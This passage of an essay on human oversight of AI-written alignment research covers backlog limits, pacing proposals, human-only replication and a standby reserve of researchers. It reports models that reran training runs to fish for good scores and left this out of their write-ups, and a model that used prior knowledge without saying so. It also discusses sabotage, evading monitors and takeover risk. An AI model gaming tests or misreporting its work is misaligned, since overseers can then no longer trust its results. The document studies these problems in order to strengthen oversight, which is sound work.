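### Setting a backlog limit

A lab could set up a backlog limit as follows.

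1. Sort findings by what depends on them. Anything that supports a claim about a model's safety, or changes how the lab trains a model, needs a full human reading. The lab can sample the rest.
2. Measure how long a proper reading takes. Have reviewers read a few dozen findings with planted flaws, without AI and without a deadline, and note how long the people who find the flaws spend. The time reviewers currently take may already reflect the pressure of the pile.
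3. Set the limit in hours. Two weeks of reading would be 1,200 hours in the example, or 300 findings. The pile reaches that size after two weeks, and from then on agents may hand over only as much as people read.
4. Label unread findings, and keep agents from using them outside isolated experiments.
5. When the pile reaches the limit, have the agents simplify or recheck what is already in it before they start on new topics.
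6. Each month, question a few reviewers without AI about findings they approved. If their answers get worse, allow more time for each finding.

The limit is most likely to fail just before a release, when managers have the strongest reason to raise it or to reclassify important findings as minor, so someone who isn't responsible for the release date should control the limit. People can also meet any limit by reading too fast to understand the findings, which would show only in their answers to the monthly questions.

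In the example, a backlog limit halves the number of findings the lab can use. The lab was never going to understand the half it gives up, but some of those unchecked results would have been correct and valuable.

### Proposals to slow AI progress itself

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not specify when or how to use these tools to slow development.

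The AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and plans for advanced AI, had recently published a much more ambitious proposal. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. But the scenario assumes that international agreement comes before serious regulation at home, which may be the wrong order. A week after the open letter, the group therefore published *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four options that the United States could adopt alone. The group had spent less than a week on them and calls them tentative.

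| Option | How it works | Weakness the group admits |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers, so none is left for training | They could generate training data in advance, and people would still find ways to run models more cheaply |
| Minimum shares of computing power | For example, at least 70% serves customers and 25% goes to safety research whose results and code the company publishes | Companies may keep their real production code out of research they must publish, which makes it less relevant |
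| Age limit on models | Companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research, and exceptions invite gaming |
| Risk ceiling | Outside assessors estimate the danger from each company's operations, and the government sets a maximum | The estimates are subjective, and companies or officials may put pressure on the assessors |

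AI Futures Project would start with the simplest option and work towards the risk ceiling, choosing only one of the two in between. It considers the risk ceiling the best option if a government can run it competently. Its example allows each of three companies an average risk of about 1% a month of an irreversible AI takeover. If the risks were independent, they would add up to about 40% in 17 months:

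$$1 - 0.99^{3 \times 17} \approx 40\%$$

The group calls the monthly figure enormously high, but thinks even this could be hard to achieve once AI is rapidly improving itself. The ceiling also depends on honest reports. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game.

The age limit matters most for automated research because it determines which agents may do the work. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Under a nine-month rule, the company could not have used any of them for AI research that year. By the time a model became eligible, outsiders would probably have been using it for months, and researchers would have had nine months to discover how it misleads people or games its tests. The rule would also delay when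 an AI is capable enough to sabotage research or train its successor to serve the AI's own goals.

In AI Futures Project's modelling, an age limit allows faster progress than minimum shares of computing power while AI is relatively weak, and slows progress more once AI is strong. The age limit also has a larger effect if AI greatly speeds up research, so sceptics of rapid self-improvement give up little by accepting it. Minimum shares gain most of their extra time while capabilities are low, which the group considers the wrong time because both the danger and the value of extra time are greater later. Members of the group chose the forecasting model's parameters, so the results show what their assumptions imply but cannot confirm them. The group also says it has not evaluated the age limit in as much depth as its preferred options.

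AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety research from the rule, but then the rule wouldn't help people absorb alignment research. The newest models could go on producing alignment findings at full speed, and the pile in the example would keep growing. Without the exemption, older agents would do the work, probably producing less of it, and reviewers would know those agents' habits better. The exemption makes sense if good ideas are the scarce resource, but if human attention is, a lab should want the age limit to cover alignment research too, at least for findings that people must judge.

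### What people do with the time

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that slowing down is useful only if people use the time well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause made little sense when others proposed it in 2023, because studying that year's models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do show deception and other failures worth studying. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He would use the time for operational excellence, alignment, interpretability (finding out what happens inside models), and testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

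Amodei proposes three steps: outside evaluators with employee-level access, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models. Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait and may lengthen it.

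A waiting period stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. It addresses a danger Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, where each generation speeds up the next and people have less and less time to verify a model before it helps build another. But a waiting period restricts only the new model. If the lab in the example already has its 1,800 unread findings when the wait begins, the older agents can keep adding to them.

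| Waiting period | Unread at the end if older agents stop | Unread at the end if they continue |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1,500 | 2,100 |
| 60 days | about 510 | about 3,090 |
| 90 days | none | about 3,730 |
| Nine months | none | 7,650 |

If a lab delays deploying a more productive model while its older agents keep working, a longer delay leaves it with more unread research. Delaying would still be safer than not delaying, because the new model would have added to the backlog faster and people would have had less time to test it. But the delay doesn't help people absorb the research unless the lab also limits the backlog.

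Anthropic's recent delay shows how a company may use the time. It postponed the pretraining of its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company says this helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 to follow. The extra staff could ease a shortage of reviewers, but outsiders can't tell from either figure whether Anthropic's researchers now understand more of what their agents have produced.

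A lab could tie the two kinds of pacing together by ending the wait when people meet a condition instead of on a set date. The new model would start research only after people had read every important finding about how the lab trained and tested it, and had answered questions about those findings without AI. The lab could keep a 14-day minimum so that nobody rushes the reading. Without a cap on older agents' output, however, people might never meet the condition, which is a good reason to introduce the cap first.

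Some critics think no such arrangement is enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Others fear that rivals who do not slow down would overtake those who do. AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States halted, so it expects pacing in one country to gain at most about a year.

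### Whether slowing down wastes the best AI help

More capable AI systems can do more alignment research, so a lab that slows down early may spend its extra months with weak assistants and then rush through the period when strong ones could have helped. AI Futures Project accepts much of this objection, which is its main reason for preferring a risk ceiling to fixed shares of computing power. Under a ceiling, a company with good evidence that its next model is safe could go ahead with it, use it for safety research, and then spend more time at that level of capability.

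Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a different reply. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but thinks this help is unlikely to keep up with the full acceleration AI could bring to pretraining. If he is right, the problem will grow faster than the help while researchers wait for better assistants. This is a forecast, though, and AI's progress on well-measured alignment problems gives some reason to hope he is too pessimistic.

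The backlog example suggests another answer to the objection, which is that AI help is most useful when people can tell whether it is right. A lab with 1,800 unread findings gains little from an agent that produces 600 a week instead of 300, but it would gain from one that explained its work better or found errors in the existing findings. A lab that slows down also keeps the assistants it already has. For work that machines can check reliably, the objection is strong, and a lab should use the best model it is allowed to. For work that is hard to supervise, people may learn enough during the months with weaker agents to supervise stronger ones.

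### Limits on computing power, and better algorithms

A limit on computing power will not restrict progress that comes from using the same power more efficiently. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, and attributes most of it to AI's help with research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer. A limit at that level would not have affected most of that year's Claude releases.

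Readers of AI 2040 raised the same objection. One argued that if researchers can still publish freely, somebody will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and proposed restricting the spread of AI research. Defenders replied that the plan tries to slow algorithmic progress, and one estimated that about 90% of this progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If that estimate is roughly right, limiting the computing power available for experiments also slows the search for better algorithms, though it would not stop a discovery that needs few experiments. AI Futures Project's minimum shares work this way because they restrict all of a company's research, not just its largest training run. The project's age limit also slows the AI researchers who would look for better algorithms.

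Another reply is to limit what models can do, however companies achieve it. That requires a measure. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Pachocki published in November 2026, proposes pretraining loss, the average surprise of a model at each next piece of a text it has not seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the piece $x_i$ that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Loss falls when a better algorithm improves the model, even if computing power stays the same. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee who was unsure that loss is the right metric but thought it much better than computing power alone.

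Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss alone will not do, because reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
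| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. It might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores. Kaplan would combine benchmarks of finished models with tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, auditors inside the company, and a delay before a new model helps build its successor. A combination is better because companies can game any single number, though it leaves more to the judgement of whoever weighs the results.

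Unlike most speed limits, Pachocki's proposal would tie the pace of AI development to how well people understand AI. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until their "ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" reached a concrete milestone, as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports. But his example of a milestone is a technical one, a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. If AI agents invented that successor, the industry could reach the milestone without anyone being able to say when the new monitor fails. Developers could close this gap by also requiring that named people at each company can explain the monitor's limits in an unaided check.

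## Having people repeat AI-produced results without AI

A backlog limit gives reviewers time to read what agents hand over. But even a careful reader starts from the agents' account of the work, and may accept an assumption they would not have made themselves. Human-only replication avoids this because people start from the claim alone and reproduce the result themselves. If their answer differs from the agents', one side has made a mistake, the difference is due to chance, or the claim leaves out something it depends on.

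### What repeating a result adds to reading it

Someone who rebuilds an experiment has to make each of the agents' decisions themselves. In Bodkin and colleagues' fictional case, the code filled in the missing scores of crashed runs, and the people who reviewed it didn't notice. Anyone writing their own version would have had to decide how to handle crashed runs, and would probably have excluded them. The two versions could then have picked different winners, which would have exposed the fault even if nobody had thought to ask about crashed runs.

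People are also less likely than a second copy of the same model to repeat the agents' mistakes, but their results are not fully independent of the agents' results. If both use a benchmark that is meant to measure honesty but actually measures consistency, they will reach the same wrong answer.

Replication also gives people practice. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, an AI agent that repeats published work, and argues that people should keep up the skill even once agents can reliably judge whether a result holds. Shen and Tamkin's trial offers indirect support, because the programmers who wrote their own code and fixed their own errors were better at debugging afterwards. Nobody has measured how much replication experienced alignment researchers would need to do to maintain their skills.

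### Who has tried it

Human-only replication of AI-produced alignment research exists mainly in outline. The closest proposal is *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a team that would implement AI safety papers from scratch, exactly as written, and then check whether each effect depends on one family of models or on a badly built baseline. The plan is not specific to AI-produced results, does not forbid the team to use AI, and has no results to report.

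A commenter on the plan suggested that labs already replicate useful techniques when they adopt them. The plan's author doubted this and replied that outsiders would not see the results anyway. Adoption is also a weak test because it shows only whether a technique improves the lab's own scores, and any flaw in the scoring would carry over to the replication. AI agents, rather than people, may well do the work of adopting it.

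Outside mathematicians have re-proved some AI-found theorems, but the best experiment on working with and without AI comes from social science. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a published paper's results from its data and code and to look for coding errors. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead.

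The human-only teams reproduced the results 94% of the time, the assisted teams 91% and the AI-led teams 37%. These events took place in 2024, so the last figure is weak evidence about current agents. The comparison between the first two groups is more useful: they reproduced results about equally often, but the human-only teams found about 0.7 more major coding errors per team. Perhaps people with an assistant read less of the code themselves, though the experiment does not establish the reason. Better assistants may have closed the gap since then.

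People produced the papers in that experiment, so it can't show how much a lab gains by avoiding errors that an AI checker shares with an AI author. It does show that a lab should not assume that adding AI to a human check will improve the check.

### Two sets of AI results that did not stand up

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

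Both models reported better results than these. When they failed to make progress, they reran almost identical training runs to get a good score by chance. Fable 5 said its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns.

Human replication is a good way to expose this trick. Suppose a method has no effect, and its scores vary from run to run around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will beat the baseline by about 1.5 points on average. If a human team decides in advance to run the method three times and report the mean, it will see a gain that large only about one time in 200.

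Owen and Bye also found that both write-ups overstated how new their methods were. Replication would not have exposed this, because a borrowed method can replicate as well as a new one. Only a reader who knows the earlier work would notice that the method was borrowed.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on questions with no score to maximise. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing time for experiments for each question. Researchers who had worked on the original papers graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

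The agents did all the engineering without human help, even when rented machines kept crashing, and their early ideas resembled the researchers' own. But the agents then abandoned good hypotheses after small, weak experiments and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could, which the grader, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

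This case shows that what a replication finds can depend on the claim the replicators are given. A team asked to confirm that those particular signals fail would probably have confirmed it, and would have had to try other signals only if asked to confirm that no internal signal works. A lab should therefore give replicators the broadest version of the claim that it intends to rely on.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the submissions and they had their own answers to the same questions. But the agents' AI reviewer never recommended acceptance either, which makes bias a less likely explanation. Neither study shows what share of a lab's AI-produced alignment results are false, but both show that somebody has to check the work behind the write-up.

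### How to run a replication

1. Choose half of the results by stakes and half at random. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* would weigh a paper's influence, how much other research depends on it, how likely it is to fail, what the replication would cost and how recent it is. For a lab, dependence should count most. Report the two halves separately, as with audits.
2. Write down the claim: what the agents did to which model, how they measured the effect, and how large it was. Give the team the starting model and data, but withhold the agents' code, intermediate results and explanation. If the team can't rebuild the method from the description, record that as a finding.
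3. Say what "without AI" means. The team will be studying an AI model, and may use ordinary software, but no AI should plan the work, write the code or interpret the results. If the benchmark relies on an AI to grade answers, people should grade a sample by hand, or both studies will inherit the grader's errors.
4. Fix the number of runs and the definition of agreement before anybody starts.
5. Have the team submit its answer before it sees the agents' code. Otherwise people will tend to search for mistakes in their own work until the numbers match, and then stop.
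6. Investigate every mismatch. Swap one component at a time between the two versions until the difference disappears, then find out which side was wrong. Compare the code behind a few matches too, since both sides can make the same mistake.

The sixth step matters because replicators also make errors. Faraday failed to reproduce several results that *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* describes as rigorous and honestly reported, and people can fail to reproduce sound results too. Sometimes the investigation will find a hidden condition, for instance that an effect appears only in small models trained on very large batches of data. If nobody can find the cause, the lab should say so and avoid relying on the result.

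### What counts as agreement

The best-known human replication project shows why the definition has to come first. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, published its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. Statistically significant effects were reported in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications. The effects in the replications averaged about half the original size.

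Other definitions of success gave different results from the same data. The replicators judged that 39% of the effects had replicated. The original effect lay within the replication's 95% confidence interval in 47% of cases. When the project pooled each original with its replication, 68% of the effects were significant. A lab that chose its definition after seeing the results could therefore report a much higher or lower success rate.

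Suppose agents claim that a training method cuts deceptive answers from 30% to 12% on 500 questions. A human team rebuilds the method, and deceptive answers fall from 30% to 22%. The team's eight-point drop has a margin of error of about five points, so the method seems to help, but the agents' 18-point drop is well outside that range. The result has replicated by the psychology project's headline test, yet a lab that built its safeguards around 12% would face nearly twice as much deception as it planned for. The definition of replication for alignment techniques should therefore include the size of the effect. Repeating the training several times would show how much of the gap comes from chance differences between runs.

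The psychology project could show that a literature was less reliable than it looked, but not why a given study failed to replicate. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues objected in 2016 that some replications had departed too far from the originals. In one, people who had never been to college had to imagine a professor calling on them in class. A successful replication also could not show that the original theory was right, since a different theory may predict the same effect. The same limits will apply to alignment research, but a lab can resolve more of the mismatches between results because it can rerun both versions of the code on the same model, which psychologists cannot do with people.

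### How independent the check has to be

A lab could relax the ban on AI by letting the team use an older model, or a current model from a different developer.

| Help allowed | Errors the check may still share with the agents | Practice for people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Assumptions common to the field, and faults in the benchmark | Most | Slow, and people make mistakes of their own |
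| An older model only | Those, plus habits from the same developer's data and training | Some, since people must do what the model can't | A failure may only mean that the model was too weak |
| A different developer's current model | Those common to the field, plus habits that developers' training methods have in common | Little, if the model does most of the work | Looks more independent than it is |

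An older model has the advantage that it can't have memorised the answer if its training ended before the result existed. Newer models' prior knowledge spoiled part of Epoch AI's test. According to Owen and Bye, GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score by building on its knowledge of the human method, which it never mentioned.

The evidence so far is discouraging about using a different developer's model as a second opinion. In Epoch AI's test, models from two companies inflated their scores with the same trick. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The companies probably train their models in similar ways, with similar rewards for results that look good.

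A lab could sensibly have another developer's model try to repeat most results, because that is cheap, and have people without AI repeat only the most important results and a few chosen at random. To check whether this division suits its own work, the lab could collect 20 past results with known errors, have both the model and the people repeat them, and record which errors each misses. If the errors the model misses are mostly ones that the lab's own agents made, its agreement with those agents is weak evidence that a result is correct.

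### An illustrative budget

Suppose a lab assigns 12 people to replication, in four teams of three, and each replication takes a team four weeks. Each team can complete three in a 13-week quarter, for a total of 12. Suppose also that a fifth of the lab's results are false, that the teams pick results at random, and that replication always exposes a false one. The chance of catching at least one false result in a quarter is then $1 - 0.8^{12}$, or 93%.

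Replication will not always expose a false result, because the team may make the same mistake or the false effect may recur by chance. If it exposes a share $d$ of them, the chance becomes $1-(1-0.2d)^{12}$:

| Share of false results that replication exposes | Chance of catching at least one in 12 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 93% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 25% | 46% |

If the lab picks only six of the 12 at random, repeating those six has a 74% chance of revealing a false result, even if repeating a false result always exposes it. Repeating the other six still protects whatever depends on them, but they don't represent the lab's results as a whole.

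False alarms take time too. Suppose the teams expose 70% of false results and wrongly fail to reproduce 10% of true ones. In an average quarter they will report about 1.7 real errors and one false alarm. If each mismatch takes a team two weeks to resolve, the lab needs more than five team-weeks but has only four to spare, so it should plan for 11 replications.

Each replication takes about 480 hours of work, roughly nine times as much as a comprehension audit. If agents produced 300 findings a week, as in the backlog example, 12 replications would cover 0.3% of the quarter's output. A lab can use replication to check a few results that a release depends on and to get a rough warning if many of the others are false, but it can't remove most false findings this way.

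### Experiments too large to repeat

People can start a large training run without AI, but a lab will rarely pay for the same run twice. Three people also can't repeat hundreds of experiments that agents ran in parallel. They can still repeat the part where an error would do the most damage. For example, they might score a few hundred of the original model's answers by hand, rerun the last stage of training from a saved copy, or test the method on a small model after writing down what they expect to see.

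A small-scale repeat of an experiment can more easily refute a claim about how a method works than confirm a claim about a large model. The effect may fail to appear only because it needs a larger model. If it does appear, someone still has to judge whether it will hold in a larger model, and people judge this badly.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies that keep as much of its information as possible. People would then have only those few studies to replicate by hand. To measure how much information the studies kept, a second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from them alone. The idea is untested, and the agent that condenses the research could leave out information that a sceptic would want to see.

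### Results that are correct but misread

Repeating a measurement can confirm the number, but it doesn't show that the agents interpreted the number correctly. In the earlier invented example of a model trained to give the same answer twice, a human team would also have found that conflicting answers fell from 310 to 40, and it might also have wrongly concluded that the model had become much more honest.

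A lab can reduce this risk by giving a second team only the question, such as "Does this training make the model more honest?", and letting it choose its own measure. Kirgis and colleagues used this design, with agents and researchers answering the same question separately. It takes a lot of researcher time, as the researchers had spent months on their answer. A quicker version is to ask the replication team to write down what the result means, and name one further result that would change its mind, before it reads the agents' explanation.

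### People who do not want to work without AI

Finding people to do the work may be harder than designing it. METR (2026) had this problem in a study of how much AI speeds up experienced software developers. It paid 57 of them to work on their own projects and randomly barred AI from some tasks. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber, and another completed none of the tasks where AI was barred.

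Money was part of the problem, since METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, but METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more. These developers could work without AI but were reluctant to, and for a lab the effect may be similar to having people who can't. If a lab asks for volunteers, it will get people who dislike AI or have little use for it, and they will pick the results easiest to repeat by hand. Its replications would then miss the work that people have most fully handed over to agents.

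The lab should therefore decide both who repeats results and which results they repeat. For its own research, METR suggests shorter, more intense experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks, all of which would suit replication. Credit may help too. Brodeur and colleagues offered co-authorship but no payment, and 288 researchers agreed to be randomly assigned to work with or without AI for a day. Four weeks without AI is a much bigger request, and AI was less useful when they ran their study in 2024. A lab could begin with single days spent re-scoring results by hand, and count a completed replication as much as a new finding in promotion decisions.

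## Keeping a reserve of researchers who can work without AI

Replication, audits and unaided tests all depend on people who can do research themselves. Labs may lose these people as experienced researchers leave and newcomers learn with AI agents. A lab, government or university can guard against this by setting up a research reserve, whose members practise enough to work without AI but may still use it for most of the week.

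### What the reserve is for

Researchers in the reserve can judge AI-produced work, continue alignment research if a lab withdraws an AI system it no longer trusts, and train their successors. These jobs require different people in different places.

Judging results takes relatively few people, because a lab can choose which results to send them. They need to be able to rebuild a doubtful experiment or identify what a result doesn't establish. They also need access to unreleased models and the code behind them, which is easiest to get inside the lab. But people who judge whether a model is safe to release shouldn't depend on its developer for promotion, so some should work for a government body with the same access.

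A lab would need a large reserve to continue its research after withdrawing an AI model. Copies of a model share its faults, so a lab that caught one agent sabotaging research would have to stop using every copy of that model. At Anthropic, where AI is involved in nearly all the research, this would disrupt most projects. The reserve would need to include engineers who can run training and maintain the safeguards on models already in use, and they would have to work inside the lab to know its systems.

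The reserve would also have to decide which of the withdrawn system's results to trust. If agents had produced 300 findings a week for six months, as in the backlog example, the reserve would have 7,800 to re-examine. At four hours a finding, this would take twenty people working full time 39 weeks. A lab can shorten this by recording in advance which findings its safety claims depend on. It might also use an older model, if it had reason to think that model did not have the same fault.

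Training successors takes a few good teachers and several years, which suits universities better than AI labs. In *How to be a scientist in the age of AI*, Mol (2026) argues that universities should concentrate on developing understanding and leave the race for results to AI companies. He adds that academics have only restricted access to the best commercial models. In the long term, he proposes that universities run open-weight models, which anyone can download, though he concedes that these are costly to run and less capable. Students who trained only at a university would therefore need to spend time in a lab before they could judge its newest systems.

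### Reactor operators and their hours on shift

Nuclear regulators have written precise rules for keeping people ready. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an operator at a US power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, which is about 11% of a full-time job. Only shifts in a crew position that requires a licence count. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under a licensed operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to duty.

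Operators also repeat their training at least every two years, with a written examination each time, and take an operating test every year. Each year they rehearse emergencies such as a loss of coolant, on a simulator if necessary. An examiner from the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, looks at the results. For some reactors, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the plant to take operators off duty if they fail the written examination, until they have retrained and passed a retake.

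The shifts keep operators familiar with the current plant, and the simulator prepares them for failures they may never meet. A research reserve needs both kinds of practice. But it is unclear from the rules how much skill 56 hours a quarter preserves, so a lab that copied the figure would have to test whether it was enough.

The comparison fails because operators and researchers prepare for different kinds of problems. An operator's licence covers a single facility, where the regulator can list the emergencies that matter, but nobody can list all the ways next year's model might mislead its supervisors, or build a simulator to practise for them.

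### Pilots and manual flying

Airline pilots face a closer version of the problem, since an autopilot does most of their work and they must take over when it fails. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), a safety notice from the US aviation regulator, advises airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions permit, including sometimes flying the whole departure and arrival by hand. It also advises them to teach and assess manual flying in training. Federal rules now require this training to include manoeuvres such as recovering from a stall.

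The notice advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them, whereas the nuclear rule is a quota. The difference makes sense because a pilot who flew by hand in bad weather to meet a quota would put passengers at risk, so the notice leaves the decision to the captain. Researchers who spend half a day without AI endanger nobody, unless they do it during an emergency. A lab can therefore set a minimum, and probably should, because people under deadline pressure will otherwise put the practice off.

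According to the FAA, a NASA study concluded that cognitive skills, such as navigation and recognising failures, erode quickly without practice. This suggests that reserve members should spend more of their hours without AI diagnosing experiments that have gone wrong, and fewer writing code that an agent could write.

Pilots have an advantage over alignment researchers because the physics of flight does not change. A pilot who learned to recover from a stall ten years ago can still use that skill today.

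### Fogbank, the material that nobody could make

The United States stopped full-scale nuclear tests in the 1990s, so its weapons laboratories have to preserve skills they can no longer fully practice. They also have the best-known case of failing to preserve a skill. Fogbank is a classified material in the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. Production ended after the original warheads were complete, and in 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, decided to restart it.

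By then, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the NNSA had few records of the process, almost all the expert staff had left, and the agency had dismantled the production plant. The NNSA knew this was one of the biggest risks to the programme. It planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, and to practise meanwhile in a small pilot plant that had survived.

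The plan was sound, but the agency didn't carry it out. It stopped work at the pilot plant in 2003 to pay for programmes with higher priority, and resumed only in 2004. The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problems cost $69 million:

| Cost of the Fogbank problems | Millions of dollars |
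|---|---|
| Solving the production problems | 22 |
| Developing a substitute material | 23 |
| Keeping the warhead assembly plant on stand-by, including its technicians' skills | 24 |

The NNSA denies that it forgot the recipe. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it says it had to rebuild a production line from nothing and that retirements made this harder. But TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts an article in a Los Alamos journal that supports the auditors' main point. Staff reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new material did not work properly because it lacked an impurity that was essential to the original. The agency may well have had the recipe, but the people using it did not know which details mattered.

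An alignment team could repeat this mistake even if its documentation is excellent. The team might record every setting of a deception test but not record that one odd-looking prompt is there to stop models from recognising the test. A newcomer who tidied up the prompt would get cleaner data, but the test would be useless because models could recognise it.

The weapons laboratories now put more effort into passing on knowledge. The Los Angeles Times (1995) described an early attempt, the Knowledge Preservation Project, in which scientists wrote down their expertise. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) has since recorded over 100 videos in which staff, many of them close to retirement, explain processes and decisions. It also runs a three-year course in which 10 to 15 designers and computational physicists study for up to 20 hours a week. Even so, one of its physicists says people take five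 to ten years to become truly productive in weapons design.

The laboratory is also designing the W93, the first new American warhead in nearly 30 years. Engineers on the project are writing down why they make each decision so that the next team can follow their reasoning. An alignment reserve likewise needs real projects, because archives and courses alone may not teach people which details matter.

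### Knowledge that goes out of date in months

All these fields preserve knowledge of things that change slowly. A W76 warhead built in the 1980s was still the right one to copy in 2008, so what a weapons designer learns in ten years can stay useful throughout a career. In alignment, a lab can train several new models within a few months, so a researcher who spent even two years mastering one family of models might finish after the lab had replaced it.

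Some of an alignment researcher's skills stay useful for many years, including statistics, experimental design, reading code and the habit of asking whether a method could have scored well without doing what it was meant to do. Knowledge of particular systems goes out of date in months, such as how the lab currently trains its models, which tests those models can recognise and what tricks its agents have learned. A reserve can maintain the lasting skills much as reactor operators and pilots maintain theirs, but it has to keep updating what it knows about current systems.

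The NNSA also had the advantage that it could compare new Fogbank with what the warhead required, and it found the faulty batches before they went into service. A reserve of researchers who had lost their judgement would go on approving research, and the lab might have no independent standard to expose the errors.

### How many people to train

Suppose a lab needs 20 capable people, 15% of them leave each year, and training takes two years. Then

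$$20 \times 0.15 = 3 \text{ must qualify each year}, \qquad 3 \times 2 = 6 \text{ are in training at any time}$$

If a quarter of trainees drop out, the lab has to start four a year and will have seven or eight in training. If each trainee needs five hours a week of an experienced colleague's time, six trainees take up 30 hours a week.

Averages are not enough to plan with. If people leave independently, there is a 17% chance that five or more of the 20 go in the same year, and a rival's hiring drive could make that much likelier. The losses may also fall in the wrong places. Suppose the 20 people cover ten subjects, two to each. The chance that both experts on a given subject leave within a year is 0.15², or about 2%, but the chance that this happens to at least one of the ten subjects is

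$$1 - (1 - 0.15^2)^{10} \approx 20\%$$

With three people per subject it falls to about 3%, but the reserve then needs 30 people. A precaution that needs fewer people is to have each person learn a second subject well enough to take it over.

The damage from a hiring freeze takes years to appear. If the lab stops taking trainees for two years, the six already in training keep qualifying during that time and the reserve stays at 20. It falls to 17 in the third year and about 14 in the fourth. By then the lab is training people again, but at three a year, the reserve recovers to only about 17 or 18 in the five years after its lowest point. The manager who ordered the freeze would see two years of savings and no harm, and might have changed jobs before the shortage began.

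### When skills change faster than training

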